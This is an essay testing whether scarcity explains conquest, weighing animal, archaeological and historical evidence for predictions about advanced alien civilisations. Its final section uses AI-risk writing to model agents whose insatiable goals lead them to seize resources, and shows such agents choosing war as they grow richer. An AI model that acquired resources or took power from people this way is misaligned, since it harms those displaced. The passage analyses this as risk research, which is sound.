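# Would advanced civilisations engage in conquest? The argument from resource scarcity and where it fails

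## The argument that scarcity explains conquest, and what it predicts

Astronomers, philosophers and writers on the long-term future have often asked how a civilisation far more capable than humanity would treat its weaker neighbours. The question bears on whether people should send messages to the stars, an issue in the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI), and on how humanity's own descendants might behave if they were one day the stronger party. One common answer is that an advanced civilisation would have no reason for conquest. On this view, people and animals fight over things in short supply, so a civilisation with more energy and material than it can use would have nothing to fight for. If it had also left biology behind, it would have shed any taste for domination that natural selection gave its ancestors. Nobody has observed such a civilisation, so the case for this answer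 depends on its premises and on how well evidence from Earth and the sky supports them.

### What counts as conquest

Conquest means taking control, by force or threat, of resources or territory that others already hold. Expansion means spreading to new places and using their resources, whether or not anyone is there. Trade differs from both because the holders agree to part with what they have. A civilisation can also do harm without intending to. *Would Contact with Extraterrestrials Benefit or Harm Humanity?* (Baum, Haqq-Misra and Domagal-Goldman, 2011) separates intentional from unintentional harm, and its examples of unintentional harm include disease, invasive species and the chance that visitors might crush humanity during an unrelated manoeuvre. People have driven species extinct in much the same way, sometimes without noticing they existed.

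A civilisation can expand without conquest by settling a planetary system that has no inhabitants. Sending a fleet to seize an inhabited system is conquest on any definition. It is harder to say whether it is conquest when a civilisation builds around a star to collect its light and leaves an inhabited planet in the dark.

The physicist Freeman Dyson proposed structures of this kind. He soon made clear that a solid shell around a star was mechanically impossible, and instead described many separate objects in orbit, each collecting a little of the light, which engineers now call a Dyson swarm (*Viability of a Dyson Swarm as a Form of Dyson Sphere*, 2021). Its effect on a planet depends on the number and position of the collectors. In *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere*, Peters (2025) calculated that only a sphere of solar cells extending beyond Earth's orbit could allow life on Earth to persist,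 and that even this would warm the planet. A partial sphere at 2.13 times Earth's distance from the Sun could turn 4% of the Sun's power into electricity while heating Earth by less than 3 degrees.

Suppose the builder puts its collectors closer to the star. The inhabitants lose the sunlight they live on, though nobody lands or fires a shot. If the builder knows about them and goes ahead because they cannot stop it, this is conquest, because it has taken by force something they held. If it never noticed them, it has harmed them by accident but not conquered them. The case matters because a builder with a reason to expand can commit conquest through indifference, without wishing to attack anyone.

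### "Advanced" and "postbiological"

In *Against the Empire*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković (2008) calls a civilisation advanced once it is immune to nearly everything that could destroy it and can manipulate its physical surroundings on a large scale with almost arbitrary precision. He places such a civilisation at Type II on the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by energy use and is the usual measure in this literature.

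The Russian astrophysicist Nikolai Kardashev introduced the scale in 1964. The original figures, which Ćirković (2016), in *Kardashev's Classification at 50+*, quotes, were about 4 × 10¹² watts for Type I (close to what humanity used at the time), 4 × 10²⁶ watts for Type II (the output of a star) and 4 × 10³⁷ watts for Type III (the output of a galaxy). Carl Sagan later set Type I at 10¹⁶ watts and added decimals. In the equivalent formula, a civilisation using power P has the rating

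K = 1 + (1/10) × log₁₀(P / 10¹⁶ watts)

so that every tenfold increase in power adds 0.1. Humanity in 2012 rated 0.72. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of the signs by which astronomers might detect technology elsewhere, calibrates the formula to the Sun's actual output and gets 0.67 from the 19.6 terawatts humanity used in 2021. At the growth rate since 1975, humanity would reach Type I around the year 2500. The Sun gives off roughly twenty trillion times as much power as humanity uses, and much of the intuition that an advanced civilisation would want for nothing comes from ratios like that one.

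The Kardashev scale is a crude measure of development. *A Less Terrifying Universe?* (2025) points out that it measures only power use, but finds no obviously better replacement. Some writers expect technology to move towards control of matter at ever smaller sizes, and *The Search for Technosignatures* contrasts this "compression hypothesis" with the "expansion hypothesis" that Kardashev's scale suggests. The scale is also of limited use in predicting conquest, because a civilisation that uses the whole output of a star (Type II) may or may not want a second one.

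A postbiological civilisation consists of minds that do not reproduce or inherit traits as organisms do. These minds might be machines, or uploads copied from living brains into computers. In principle, an advanced civilisation need not be postbiological, although many writers assume it would be.

### The argument in five premises

With those terms in place, the reassuring answer comes apart into five premises and a conclusion.

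1. Conquest happens because resources are scarce (the scarcity premise).
2. An advanced civilisation has all the resources it has reason to want (the abundance premise).
3. Evolved drives to dominate and spread disappear once a civilisation is no longer biological (the motive premise).
4. Without scarcity and evolved drives, nothing else gives sufficient reason to conquer (the no-other-reason premise).
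5. What holds for a typical advanced civilisation holds for all of them, or for all that matter (the generality premise).

Therefore, advanced civilisations will not conquer.

If scarcity were the only cause of conquest, the scarcity and abundance premises would be enough to rule out conquest by any civilisation that fitted the description, and the motive and no-other-reason premises would be unnecessary. That is a very strong reading of the scarcity premise. On a weaker reading, scarcity is the main or original cause, so abundance removes one reason for conquest but leaves others. The most obvious of these is temperament. Natural selection shaped creatures that competed for limited food and territory, and the dispositions it gave them may persist when resources are plentiful. The motive premise addresses these dispositions, but it applies only to postbiological civilisations, so it does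 not cover a rich civilisation of biological organisms.

The premise that there is no reason for conquest other than scarcity has to rule out religion, ideology, fear of a neighbour, and aims that no human being has thought of. One convincing counterexample would refute it.

We need the generality premise to judge whether Earth is safe, because a single conqueror within reach would be enough to put it in danger. We can describe what most advanced civilisations are like without that premise.

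If the abundance and motive premises are true, they remove most of the reasons for settling an empty system as well as for seizing an inhabited one. But evidence that a civilisation would expand is not by itself evidence that it would attack anyone, since it might settle only unoccupied places.

### Two other routes to the same conclusion

The cost argument holds that conquest across interstellar distances costs more than it gains, whatever the motive. It doesn't depend on abundance or the loss of evolved drives, so it would apply even to a hungry and belligerent civilisation. Popular discussions often combine it with the argument from abundance. In Rowan's *Could Extraterrestrials Really Invade Earth, and How?*, the SETI astronomer Seth Shostak observes that space travel is expensive and also that "Anything that we have here, they could find where they live." The second point would still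 hold if space travel were cheap.

Others expect advanced civilisations to be too moral to conquer. Such restraint could hold even when resources are scarce, because it limits what a civilisation allows itself to do, whatever it wants. *Scientists weigh in on Stephen Hawking's alien warning* (Khan, 2010) reports physicist GianCarlo Ghirardi's view that scientific development should bring ethical development with it, at least in beings anything like humans. Baum and colleagues describe a mechanism that might produce the same result. Uncooperative civilisations may tend to destroy themselves, in which case the long-lived ones would be those that had outgrown aggression.

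There are two good reasons to doubt the moral route. The writer Keith Cooper criticises the inference from long survival to peacefulness because a xenophobic civilisation could be at peace with its own kind and malevolent towards life on other planets. The second reason comes from Baum and colleagues themselves, who imagine a civilisation with a fully impartial ethics that values lives equally wherever they occur. Such a civilisation might destroy humanity on principle if it could support more lives by using humanity's resources more efficiently. So moral progress rules out conquest only if it leads to a morality that gives those who already hold resources some claim to them, and showing that it must would take a separate argument.

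### Ćirković's empire-state and city-state

*Against the Empire* is the fullest statement of the argument from abundance and lost motives. Ćirković builds it around two deliberately extreme models. One is the "empire-state", the familiar picture of a civilisation that spreads from star to star. In this model, limits to growth are soft, and the civilisation overcomes them by drawing on the resources of an ever larger volume of space. Its population grows more or less indefinitely, and it ends up as a Type III civilisation or something close to one.

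The "city-state" concentrates on using its resources more efficiently, above all in computation. Beyond some size, expansion makes it less efficient, because signals take time to cross a large territory, bandwidth is finite and noise accumulates. It therefore lives off its home planetary system and perhaps a few neighbouring ones, from which it might carry material home without settling there. In Ćirković's account, it still watches the Galaxy closely through miniature probes, much as the Greek city-states kept agents and scouts abroad. Real civilisations, on his account, would mix elements of both models.

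The five premises are all recognisable in the paper, but their support is very uneven. For abundance, Ćirković relies on molecular nanotechnology, which he expects to make resource use so efficient that empire is no longer an economic necessity. The motive premise gets the most attention. Ćirković observes that many technological optimists attribute human expansion to evolved biology, yet expect postbiological descendants to keep expanding. If biology supplied the motive, the motive should disappear when biology does. This is a fair objection to anyone who holds both views, but it is weaker against someone who never thought biology was the whole explanation.

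Ćirković gives very little support for the no-other-reason premise. He names religious fervour and a feeling of moral superiority as other explanations that people have given for expansion in the past, but dismisses both in one sentence, without argument, as unlikely to play a significant role. His thesis concerns the "generic" path of advanced civilisations, and he concludes that the share of paths leading to galactic empires is very small or vanishing. Those are different claims, and the difference would matter greatly to anyone living near an exception. He also appeals to the cost of expansion, the lack of visible empires in the sky, and human history, which he concedes is the weakest ground of all.

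Most of this is an argument against expansion of any kind, even into empty systems. Ćirković addresses conquest separately only occasionally, as when he remarks that costs climb steeply if other beings already occupy the sites, or that taking resources controlled by another intelligent species would be an act of aggression. The thesis therefore claims much more than is needed to predict peace. Showing that advanced civilisations spread would refute the city-state model without showing that they take what others hold.

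### Nothing here worth taking, and Hawking's raiders

Outside the technical literature, the argument is usually simply that Earth has nothing an interstellar visitor could not get more easily elsewhere. The astrobiologist Lewis Dartnell considers what visitors might want in Literary Hub's *Why Would Aliens Even Bother with Earth?*. Anyone who can build robots would have no use for slaves. Human flesh would probably not be nutritious, since even a visitor made of the same kinds of molecules might use their mirror images. Jupiter's moon Europa has more liquid water than Earth, comets and icy moons hold more still, and none of it would have to be lifted out of Earth's gravity. Most of Earth's iron sank to the core while the planet was molten, and the crust is poor in useful metals, whereas some asteroids are thought to be nearly pure metal. A visitor that needed living space might do better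 with a lifeless planet, where no native microbes would interfere with its own biology.

This version needs a weaker kind of abundance than Ćirković's. The visitors may want a great deal, as long as they can get it more easily from places that nobody holds, so the popular argument is compatible with a civilisation that expands without end. It has little bearing on the inhabited planet that goes dark, because there the visitors want the star's light and the planet is only in the way. It also holds only while the unclaimed supply lasts, and only for goods that are common. Dartnell allows that rich ores of certain metals may be rare, because plate tectonics concentrates the metals and few rocky planets may have it. Earth's crust might then be worth a visit, with the biosphere "merely an inconvenience".

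Nautilus' *What Military Theory Tells Us About Future Space Warfare* (2016) presents the case of Janne Korhonen, an economics graduate student who has written on interstellar strategy, that aliens would have little reason to attack because war is typically over resources. The popular argument usually relies on this premise about human wars without stating it. The supporting evidence is a count by the historian John Bakeless, who found economic motives strongly connected to the control of natural resources in 14 of the 20 wars between 1878 and 1918. The premise does not explain the other six wars, and a state can fight to control resources without being short of them.

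In April 2010 the physicist Stephen Hawking used the same scarcity logic to reach the opposite prediction. Discover quotes his warning about aliens in massive ships who, "having used up all the resources from their home planet", had become nomads looking for planets to conquer and colonise. They would mine each new world for material to build more ships and then move on, according to Moskowitz in *If Aliens Exist, They May Come to Get Us, Stephen Hawking Says*. Hawking compared their arrival to Columbus's in America.

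Hawking and Dartnell both assume that need drives conquest, and they disagree only about whether aliens would be short of resources. Hawking's aliens attack because they have run out, while Dartnell's leave Earth alone because they have enough. The public debate that followed was therefore mostly about what aliens would lack, and it did little to test whether scarcity explains conquest.

On the narrower point, Hawking's critics have the stronger argument. Moskowitz reports that in the same television series Hawking suggested aliens might surround a star with millions of mirrors and collect all of its energy. A civilisation able to do that is unlikely to need to scavenge. The nomads were after building material rather than energy, but the asteroids would supply that. Baum and colleagues add that a civilisation that exhausts its resources is likely to collapse before it gets very far. Long-lived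 civilisations should therefore mostly be those that have learned to manage their own resources, and they would not need Earth's.

Baum and colleagues also describe an exception, a civilisation that expands at the fastest rate it can sustain. It would manage its resources well but still be eager to consume whatever more it could reach. They expect that it would probably consume everything on Earth, and destroy humanity if humanity got in its way, even though it had never run short of resources.

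## Is scarcity what causes conquest among humans and other animals?

The scarcity premise could mean that scarcity is necessary for conquest, that it is sufficient, or that it only makes conquest more likely. The argument that advanced civilisations would be peaceful works only if scarcity is necessary, or very nearly so. If scarcity is merely sufficient, or only makes conquest more likely, abundance might make conquest rarer but would not end it.

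The word "scarcity" is also ambiguous. In everyday use it means a shortage, where people do not have enough to live on or to live as they are used to living. Economists call a good scarce whenever people want more of it than is freely available. In that sense, almost every war over land or oil is over something scarce, even when the richest state in the world starts it. The economists' definition makes the premise nearly impossible to refute, so evidence from Earth can test only the claim about shortage. It also makes abundance far harder to reach, because a civilisation would have to want nothing more.

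### Chimpanzees and the price of a raid

Chimpanzees kill members of neighbouring groups without religious or ideological motives, so they are a fairly clean test of how much food and territory can explain. One of the best-documented cases is the Ngogo community in Uganda's Kibale National Park. John Mitani, David Watts and Sylvia Amsler reported in 2010 that the community had killed 21 members of neighbouring groups between 1998 and 2008, 13 of them in an area to the north-east. In 2009 the community moved into that area and enlarged its territory by 6.4 square kilometres, or 22%.

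*Female fertility and infant survivorship increase following lethal intergroup aggression* (Wood, Watts and colleagues, 2025) examines whether the killers' community gained offspring as a result. Ngogo females bore 15 infants in the three years before the expansion and 37 in the three years after it. The chance that an infant would die before the age of three fell from 41% to 8%. At the later rates, a female who lived to 50 would have an average of 7.4 offspring survive to age three, compared with 2.2 at the earlier rates. The share of trees in fruit was no higher after the expansion than before, which is evidence against the change being due to a run of good fruiting years.

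This evidence comes from one community and one expansion, with no comparison group. Food may also not fully explain the gain. Chimpanzees often kill the infants of other groups, so Ngogo's young may have survived better partly because so many hostile neighbours were dead. The gain is still large enough to show why natural selection could favour such raids, but it does not show that hunger caused them. A group with enough food can still raise more young on a larger territory, and members of the same team had earlier recorded a long-term rise in Ngogo's fruit supply.

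Comparisons between sites suggest that chimpanzees kill when they can do so at little risk to themselves. *Lethal aggression in Pan is better explained by adaptive strategies* (Wilson et al., 2014) compiles 152 killings from 18 chimpanzee and 4 bonobo communities. Killing rates rose with population density and with the number of adult males. Density might reflect competition for food, but the number of males measures strength. Ngogo had more than 150 members, about three times as many as communities studied elsewhere, and patrols typically attacked only with overwhelming numerical superiority, according to Mitani, quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Chimpanzee gangs fight and kill for land, new research suggests*. *Parochial cooperation in wild chimpanzees* (Lemoine, Samuni et al., 2022) reviews experiments in which researchers played the calls of strangers to wild chimpanzees. Combined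 with mathematical models, the responses suggest that a party enters a contest when it outnumbers the other side by about 1.5 to one.

The Rekambo community in Gabon is one exception to this pattern. It had only seven or eight adult males and lived at a modest density, yet its members killed neighbours at a rate of 0.8 a year. *Intercommunity interactions and killings in central chimpanzees* ranks this rate second among the long-term study communities, after Ngogo's 1.38.

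Plentiful food may reduce killing by making potential victims harder to attack, rather than by making attackers less willing, as the scarcity premise suggests. Lemoine and colleagues describe the hypothesis that abundant and predictable food eases competition within a group, which lets chimpanzees travel in larger parties and leaves fewer isolated individuals for neighbours to ambush. Other researchers have proposed the same explanation for the lack of lethal raiding in bonobos, which often spend long periods with other groups, according to *A lethal incident during an intergroup encounter in bonobos*. Nobody has compared food supply across sites systematically enough to test this explanation.

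In 2015 two clusters within the Ngogo chimpanzee community began to avoid each other, and by 2018 they had become separate groups, a Western one with 83 members and a Central one with 107. Between 2018 and 2024 the Western group killed seven adult males and 17 infants from the Central group, according to UT Austin's *First Clearly Documented Split in World's Largest Known Chimpanzee Community* (2026). The primatologist Aaron Sandel, who led the study, attributes the split to broken social ties. In Scientific American's *Two hundred chimpanzees are embroiled in a 'civil war'*, he suspects that several things strained those ties: the community's unusual size, competition over food and reproduction, changes of alpha male, and diseases that killed adults who had linked the clusters.

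Food is only one of several strains on that list. The community had 154 members in early 2010, just after it took the north-eastern territory, and the two groups it split into had 190 in total in 2018. If crowding did contribute to the split, the births that followed the first conquest contributed to the next round of killing.

### Shortage and the fear of shortage in small societies

Among humans, some of the best evidence that scarcity raises the odds of violence comes from central California. *Resource scarcity drives lethal aggression among prehistoric hunter-gatherers in central California* (Allen, Bettinger and colleagues, 2016) uses records of 3,939 burials from the last 1,500 years of prehistory. It compares rates of sharp-force injuries, such as cut marks and embedded projectile points, in the territories of different language groups with satellite estimates of plant growth, a rough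 measure of how much food the land could supply. A larger share of people had these wounds where the land was less productive. Productivity alone accounted for about 30% of the variation. The complexity of a group's political leadership made no significant difference once the analysis allowed for productivity.

The result does not extend to blunt-force head injuries, which did not vary with productivity or politics. These injuries were also much less often fatal, since only 24% clearly dated from around the time of death, compared with 94% of sharp-force wounds. Bones cannot be used to distinguish a raid from a murder, or an attacker from a defender, so the study measures lethal violence in general, of which conquest is an unknown part.

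Despite their title, Allen and colleagues also doubt that food shortage itself caused the killing. If people spread out so that everyone gathered food at about the same rate, those on poor land were no hungrier than those on rich land, but they needed larger territories. They would therefore have known their neighbours less well and had vaguer borders, so more of their disputes might have turned violent through misunderstanding.

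*Subsistence strategy mediates ecological drivers of human violence* (McCool, Vernon and colleagues, 2022) compared 53 populations around the world and found that the effect of rich land on violence depends on how people make their living. Farmers were most violent where land was poor and patchy, as the scarcity premise predicts, but foragers were most violent where it was productive and uniform. McCool and colleagues suggest that mobile foragers cannot store or own much, so they fight for status, mates and allies, and a good food supply gives them the energy to do so. Farmers can accumulate wealth, which makes land and stores worth fighting for.

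The reversal is uncertain because it coincides with a change in what the researchers counted. They used injured skeletons for farmers, but ethnographers' records of killings for foragers and people who mix foraging with farming. The ethnographic sample also covers only 19 populations, and the Californian hunter-gatherers show the opposite trend. Together, the two studies give little support to any single rule linking poor land to violence.

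*Resource Unpredictability, Mistrust, and War* (Ember and Ember, 1992) examined how different kinds of scarcity relate to war, drawing on a standard sample of 186 mostly preindustrial societies. Coders read ethnographic accounts and rated how often each society fought. They also rated the threat of famine, the threat of natural disasters that destroy food, and chronic shortage, such as a hungry season every year. The main analysis left out societies that an outside power had pacified.

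According to the summary of the results in *Toward the Evolution of a More Civil World* (Ember and Ember, 2004), the threat of disasters was the strongest predictor of frequent war (standardised coefficient 0.59), followed by teaching children to mistrust others (0.30). Together the two accounted for half the variation in the frequency of war, and for two-thirds of it in societies without a state. Chronic shortage did not predict war in a similar analysis. Any degree of threat seemed to be enough to make war frequent. Societies that remembered disasters but had suffered none in the 25 years under study fought as often as societies that had just been through one.

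The Embers conclude that people go to war mainly from fear of a shortage they cannot predict. They point out that victors almost always took land or other resources, even when they had no resource problems at the time. These findings are correlations between coders' ratings, so a third factor could be causing both disasters and war. But if the Embers are right, current shortage is neither necessary nor sufficient for conquest, because societies with enough to eat still take land and going hungry every year does not make societies fight more.

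The finding also implies that present abundance would not be enough to prevent war, because people with plenty of food still fought when they feared that a disaster such as a flood would cause shortages later. A civilisation would need to be confident of its future supply as well as rich now. Fear of what neighbours might do can be a separate cause of war.

### Conquest in good years

Conquerors need horses, food and soldiers, all of which are easier to get when resources are plentiful. The Mongol Empire is one example. In *Pluvials, Droughts, the Mongol Empire, and Modern Mongolia*, Neil Pederson, Amy Hessl and colleagues (2014) reconstructed rainfall in central Mongolia from tree rings covering more than a thousand years. They found that the years from 1211 to 1225, when Genghis Khan's armies were advancing across Asia, were persistently wet to a degree unmatched in the record. The rain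 produced more grass, which supported more horses and livestock to carry and feed an army.

The tree rings show that the conquests coincided with plenty, which counts against the idea that the Mongols began them because their pastures had failed, but they cannot show that the rain caused the conquests. Genghis Khan united the Mongol tribes in 1206, before the wet spell began, and the same record shows a severe drought in the 1180s that may have contributed to the disorder in which he rose to power. Drought may therefore have helped to break up the old order, and the later rain may have helped the empire expand.

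Price shocks in Colombia separate the two effects more convincingly. In *Commodity Price Shocks and Civil Conflict*, Oeindrila Dube and Juan Vargas (2013) studied the country's long civil war between 1988 and 2005. World prices for coffee and oil changed for reasons that had little to do with fighting in any one Colombian district, so they could compare districts that produced these goods with those that did not. Violence rose more in coffee-growing areas when coffee prices fell, and more in oil-producing areas when oil prices rose.

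Dube and Vargas attribute the difference to how each good is produced. Growing coffee takes many workers, so a fall in its price lowers wages and makes joining an armed group more attractive. Oil needs few workers, so a rise in its price has little effect on wages but increases the revenue that armed groups can seize. In oil areas, paramilitary attacks and kidnappings of politicians and community leaders increased, which fits an attempt to capture that revenue. Both poverty and wealth therefore led to violence. The study concerns a civil war, not conquest of one society by another, but taking another party's oil money by force is similar to conquest on a small scale.

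The evidence on livestock raiding in Kenya is contradictory. Witsenburg and Adano (2009), in *Of Rain and Raids*, found that raids in northern Kenya were more violent in wetter periods. Carol Ember and colleagues (2012) found that violence in Turkana District, in the north-west, was most intense in dry months and drought years. Both could be right about their own districts. *African Range Wars* presents a theoretical model in which conflict between herding groups depends on how unequal the groups are and how well the state protects property. In the model, when inequality is severe, the poorer group gives up herding for banditry and the richer one raids in retaliation. Even-handed protection by the state reduces the fighting without changing how much anyone has.

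### Empires that did not start from want

In *Galactic Extremism* (2019), the astrobiologist Caleb Scharf briefly argues from history against scarcity as the cause of conquest. Neither overcrowding nor immediate shortage seems to have driven Genghis Khan, and Scharf thinks the same is true of the Romans, the Russians and the British. They all wanted more wealth and power, "but not because they started out with none". Scharf suspects that threats to survival, or leaders with extreme ambitions, are more likely than overpopulation to drive a civilisation across interstellar space.

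This is an assertion in a short essay, and a historian could find particular campaigns in which the need for land mattered. But the British Empire is hard to explain by scarcity. Britain built much of it while it was the world's leading industrial economy. It wanted markets and raw materials, but its people were richer than most of those it conquered. If need drove conquest, we would expect poorer peoples to conquer richer ones.

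A state can fight over resources without being short of them, so John Bakeless's count of wars with economic motives doesn't show that scarcity causes conquest. Nautilus adds that the count would be higher if it included colonial conquests, which were resource grabs against weak opposition. But many of the states that fought those wars were among the richest there had ever been.

Ćirković, by contrast, argues that colonial expansion has been the exception in history. There have been no more than about two dozen imperial powers, he says, from Assyria to the contemporary United States, against countless city-states in Greece, Italy, Mexico and elsewhere. He adds that the costs of European colonialism seem on balance to have outweighed the benefits, most clearly for Spain and Portugal.

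Counting powers is the wrong way to measure how common conquest is. One empire can absorb hundreds of city-states, so successful conquest would produce exactly this imbalance. City-states also conquered. Rome began as one, and Ćirković himself mentions the Athenian Empire. Small societies fought often too. The Embers report that more than 70% of the unpacified societies in their sample fought every year, and fewer than 10% had little or no war. The victors usually took something, even though they never built an empire.

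Counting people gives the opposite picture. In *Aliens*, Peter Turchin writes that 99.9% of humanity now lives in large-scale societies organised as states. The same website summarises a study by Thomas Currie, Turchin and colleagues (2020) of 3,000 years of Afro-Eurasian history, which found that large societies arose more often where farming was older and warfare was more intense, but found no support for the idea that naturally fertile regions produced more of them. Small, independent city-states may have been typical for a long time, but they did not survive well beside larger neighbours.

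Ćirković's point about costs doesn't help the scarcity premise, because people may attempt conquest even when it leaves their country worse off. Spain may have lost overall from its empire, but it conquered anyway. Rulers, soldiers and merchants can profit from a conquest that makes their country poorer, and people can misjudge what a conquest will bring.

### Rich states and whether conquest pays

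Since 1945, wealthy industrial states have mostly stopped annexing their neighbours. This is the best historical evidence for a link between abundance and peace, but how strongly it supports that link depends on why they stopped.

Steven Pinker's *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) places the change within a decline of violence that stretches back thousands of years. Pinker, the best-known defender of this decline, attributes it to governments with a monopoly on force, the growth of trade, the rising influence of women, wider sympathy for strangers and the spread of reasoned argument. He also considers affluence and competition for resources, but sets both aside because neither consistently tracks the rise and fall of violence.

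Turchin, who studies the evolution of societies, accepts that a person's chance of being killed by another person has fallen at least tenfold over a few thousand years. He attributes most of this decline to cooperation on an ever larger scale. Large societies suppressed violence among their own members, while wars between societies grew but killed a smaller share of a much larger population. He denies that this makes contact with aliens any safer. In human history, wars between culturally dissimilar peoples have been much more likely to involve atrocities and genocide, and no two human cultures are as different as two species from different planets. If Turchin is right, the decline shows how well people treat members of their own society but is little evidence of how a society treats outsiders.

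Researchers also disagree about whether the recent peace is statistically a trend. Large wars are rare and vary enormously in size, so long quiet periods can occur by chance. Aaron Clauset (2018), in *Trends and Fluctuations in the Severity of Interstate Wars*, modelled the wars since 1823 and estimated that the post-war peace would have to last another century or more before it stood out from the earlier pattern. Something may still have changed, but a few peaceful decades are weak evidence for a prediction about civilisations millions of years old.

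If something has changed, wealth is only one possible cause. Rich states also tend to be democracies, to belong to alliances, and to have nuclear weapons or protectors who do. Democracy may matter independently of wealth. The Embers found that among small societies that were not rich by any modern standard, those in which more adults took part in community decisions had less internal war.

Another explanation is that rich states would still like more but can no longer get it by conquest. In *The Great Illusion* (1910), the journalist Norman Angell argued that modern wealth rests on credit and contracts. An invader who confiscated it would destroy much of its value and damage his own country's banks and trade. If he left property with its owners, his people would gain nothing from the annexation. Angell claimed that conquest was futile, not impossible, so the outbreak of war in Europe four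 years later does not refute him. It does show that the futility of conquest does little to prevent war.

Peter Liberman (1996), in *Does Conquest Pay?*, tested the economic claim against occupations of industrial societies, including Nazi rule in Western Europe and Soviet control of Eastern Europe. He found that a ruthless occupier could extract a great deal. Industrial economies produce a large surplus over what their people need to survive, and modern transport and communications help an occupier police the population. Most people comply, because resistance is dangerous and unlikely to succeed unless many others join in.

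Stephen Brooks (2005), in *Producing Security*, replied that production has changed since then. Companies now spread production of a single product over many countries, so a conqueror who seizes one country gets only a fragment of the production process. Investors can go elsewhere, and an economy that depends on new ideas is likely to suffer under coercion. Brooks expected this effect among the most advanced economies but not among poorer states. He did not argue that trade always brings peace, and *Trade and Warfare in Cross-Cultural Perspective* found no overall correlation between the importance of trade and the frequency of war in a sample of mostly preindustrial cultures.

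Brooks is probably right about modern economies built on electronics and finance, and Liberman about those built on coal, steel and heavy industry. On either view, whether conquest is profitable depends on what the conqueror wants and whether it needs the inhabitants' cooperation to get it. An oil field, unlike a software company, does not lose most of its value if the staff flee, which is one reason Iraq could hope to profit from seizing Kuwait in 1990.

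An advanced civilisation that wanted energy and raw material would be in Iraq's position, because a star gives off as much energy, and an asteroid contains as much metal, after its previous owners have gone. The economic restraint that Angell and Brooks describe would protect a planet only if the stronger party wanted something its inhabitants had to supply willingly, such as knowledge or art.

### From Earth to other civilisations

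All this evidence comes from related primates on one planet, and inferences from it weaken as the cases become less like the ones studied. National Geographic reports that Mitani thought the 2010 chimpanzee findings probably revealed little about the more varied reasons humans go to war. Inferences from humans to an unknown species, or to machines, are much weaker still.

Still, counterexamples from Earth are enough to refute the universal claim that conquest never happens without shortage. A defender can instead say that the Mongols and the British acted on dispositions that scarcity had bred into their ancestors. That is plausible, and the benefits the Ngogo chimpanzees gained from their raids suggest how selection might have favoured such dispositions. But the prediction of peace would then rest on the motive premise.

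No recorded society has had everything it wanted. The richest states were rich compared with their neighbours but still wanted more, so we cannot tell from their behaviour what a satisfied civilisation would do.

Some of the findings depend less on biology than others. Colombian armed groups fought harder for oil when it was worth more, and chimpanzee patrols attacked when they had the numbers to do so safely. Any agent that compares gains with risks has a reason to behave the same way, whatever its ancestry. Chimpanzees seem to enter contests only when they outnumber their rivals by about 1.5 to one, and the gap in strength between two civilisations that arose millions of years apart could be much larger.

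## Does abundance remove the reason to take more?

The abundance premise, that an advanced civilisation has all the resources it has reason to want, could mean three things. The civilisation may have enough to keep everyone warm and fed. It may have had enough to achieve nearly all its goals. Or it may have so much that more energy or matter would be of no use to it. Only a civilisation in the third situation has no reason to take more.

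Comparing the Sun's output with humanity's needs shows only that a star could keep a very large population alive. People in rich countries already use far more energy than they need to survive, much of it on things their ancestors never thought of wanting. A civilisation's goals would determine what it did with a whole star.

### Satiable and insatiable goals

A goal is satiable if a limited amount of resources can satisfy it almost completely, and insatiable if more resources would always further it. *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, from the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book on the dangers of AI, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the need for oxygen as a satiable example. A diver whose equipment fails will fight to reach the surface, but people with enough air do not stockpile canisters of it. Desires for wealth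 and the acclaim of one's peers are harder to satisfy, and a wish to improve the world may have no upper limit.

The difference matters most when taking more is risky. Suppose an agent with resources R can start a war that will double them with probability 0.99 and otherwise destroy it. Suppose also that it picks the option with the highest expected utility, which means that it weights the value of each outcome by its probability. If its utility is simply R, peace is worth R and war is worth 0.99 × 2R = 1.98R, so it fights. Now give it a satiable goal instead, with utility

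U = R / (R + k)

where k is the amount of resources that satisfies the goal halfway. Utility can approach 1 but never reach it. An agent with R = 1,000k already has a utility of about 0.9990. Victory would raise this only to 0.9995, so the war is worth 0.99 × 0.9995, or about 0.9895, and the agent declines.

The abundance premise is most convincing here, because greater wealth makes the agent more cautious. With only R = k, it would go to war whenever its chance of losing was below 25%, but with R = 1,000k, it would accept no more than a 1 in 2,002 chance of losing. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, concludes that people might reduce the danger from AI by building systems whose demands take few resources to satisfy, and by committing to narrow the gap between what such a system gets from cooperating and what it would get from successful aggression.

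But the agent still has a reason to take more. The first k it acquires raises its utility by 0.5 and the thousand-and-first by only about a millionth, but that is still a gain, so it would take more whenever it could do so without loss or risk. War against an equal would lower its expected utility, but taking things from someone who cannot resist may raise it.

An agent with an insatiable goal is not always reckless either. An agent whose utility is log R always wants more, but it refuses any gamble that might leave it with nothing, because log R falls without limit as R approaches zero. An agent whose utility is R would accept the war with a 99% chance of winning every time, and after 300 such wars it would have about a 5% chance of still existing. Civilisations that have lasted for millions of years are therefore unlikely to accept such gambles, unless they have fought only opponents they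 were sure to beat.

Most agents we know of have many goals at once. If Anyone Builds It points out that a satiable preference added to an insatiable one makes an insatiable whole, so a single goal that can always use more is enough. How much this matters depends on how rich the agent is. Suppose the satiable agent also has a second, very weak goal, worth one ten-millionth of a unit of utility for every k it owns:

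U = R / (R + k) + R / (10,000,000k)

This agent becomes more willing to fight as it gets richer. With R = 1,000k, the second goal contributes almost nothing, and the agent chooses peace (0.9991 for peace against 0.9897 for war). With R = 1,000,000k, it has almost completed its first goal, so nearly everything it can still gain comes from the second, and it chooses war (1.1880 for war against 1.1000 for peace).

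*If Anyone Builds It* argues that even an AI whose only goal was to paint a particular car red could use unlimited resources. It could keep checking that the car was red and building defences against anyone who might repaint it. That is true, but the gains from more checking would shrink very quickly. A machine that is already 99.9999% sure of the car's colour would gain almost nothing by conquering a galaxy to become surer, so it would do so only if conquest took almost no resources. The gains from more defences depend on how much of a threat the machine expects from others.

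A civilisation that wanted above all to preserve untouched nature, or to live on as little as possible, would have a reason not to expand. But abundance doesn't produce such goals, and a poor civilisation could have them too.

### Goods that stay scarce

Some goods remain scarce however rich everyone becomes. Only one member of a group can be the most admired, and if everybody's wealth doubles, everybody's rank stays the same. Economists call goods that depend on rank positional goods. Unique places also remain scarce. There is only one Jerusalem, and a species has only one planet on which it evolved. The Galaxy has one supermassive black hole at its centre. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, note that the largest black holes are currently far colder than the space around them, so a civilisation might want this one to absorb its waste heat.

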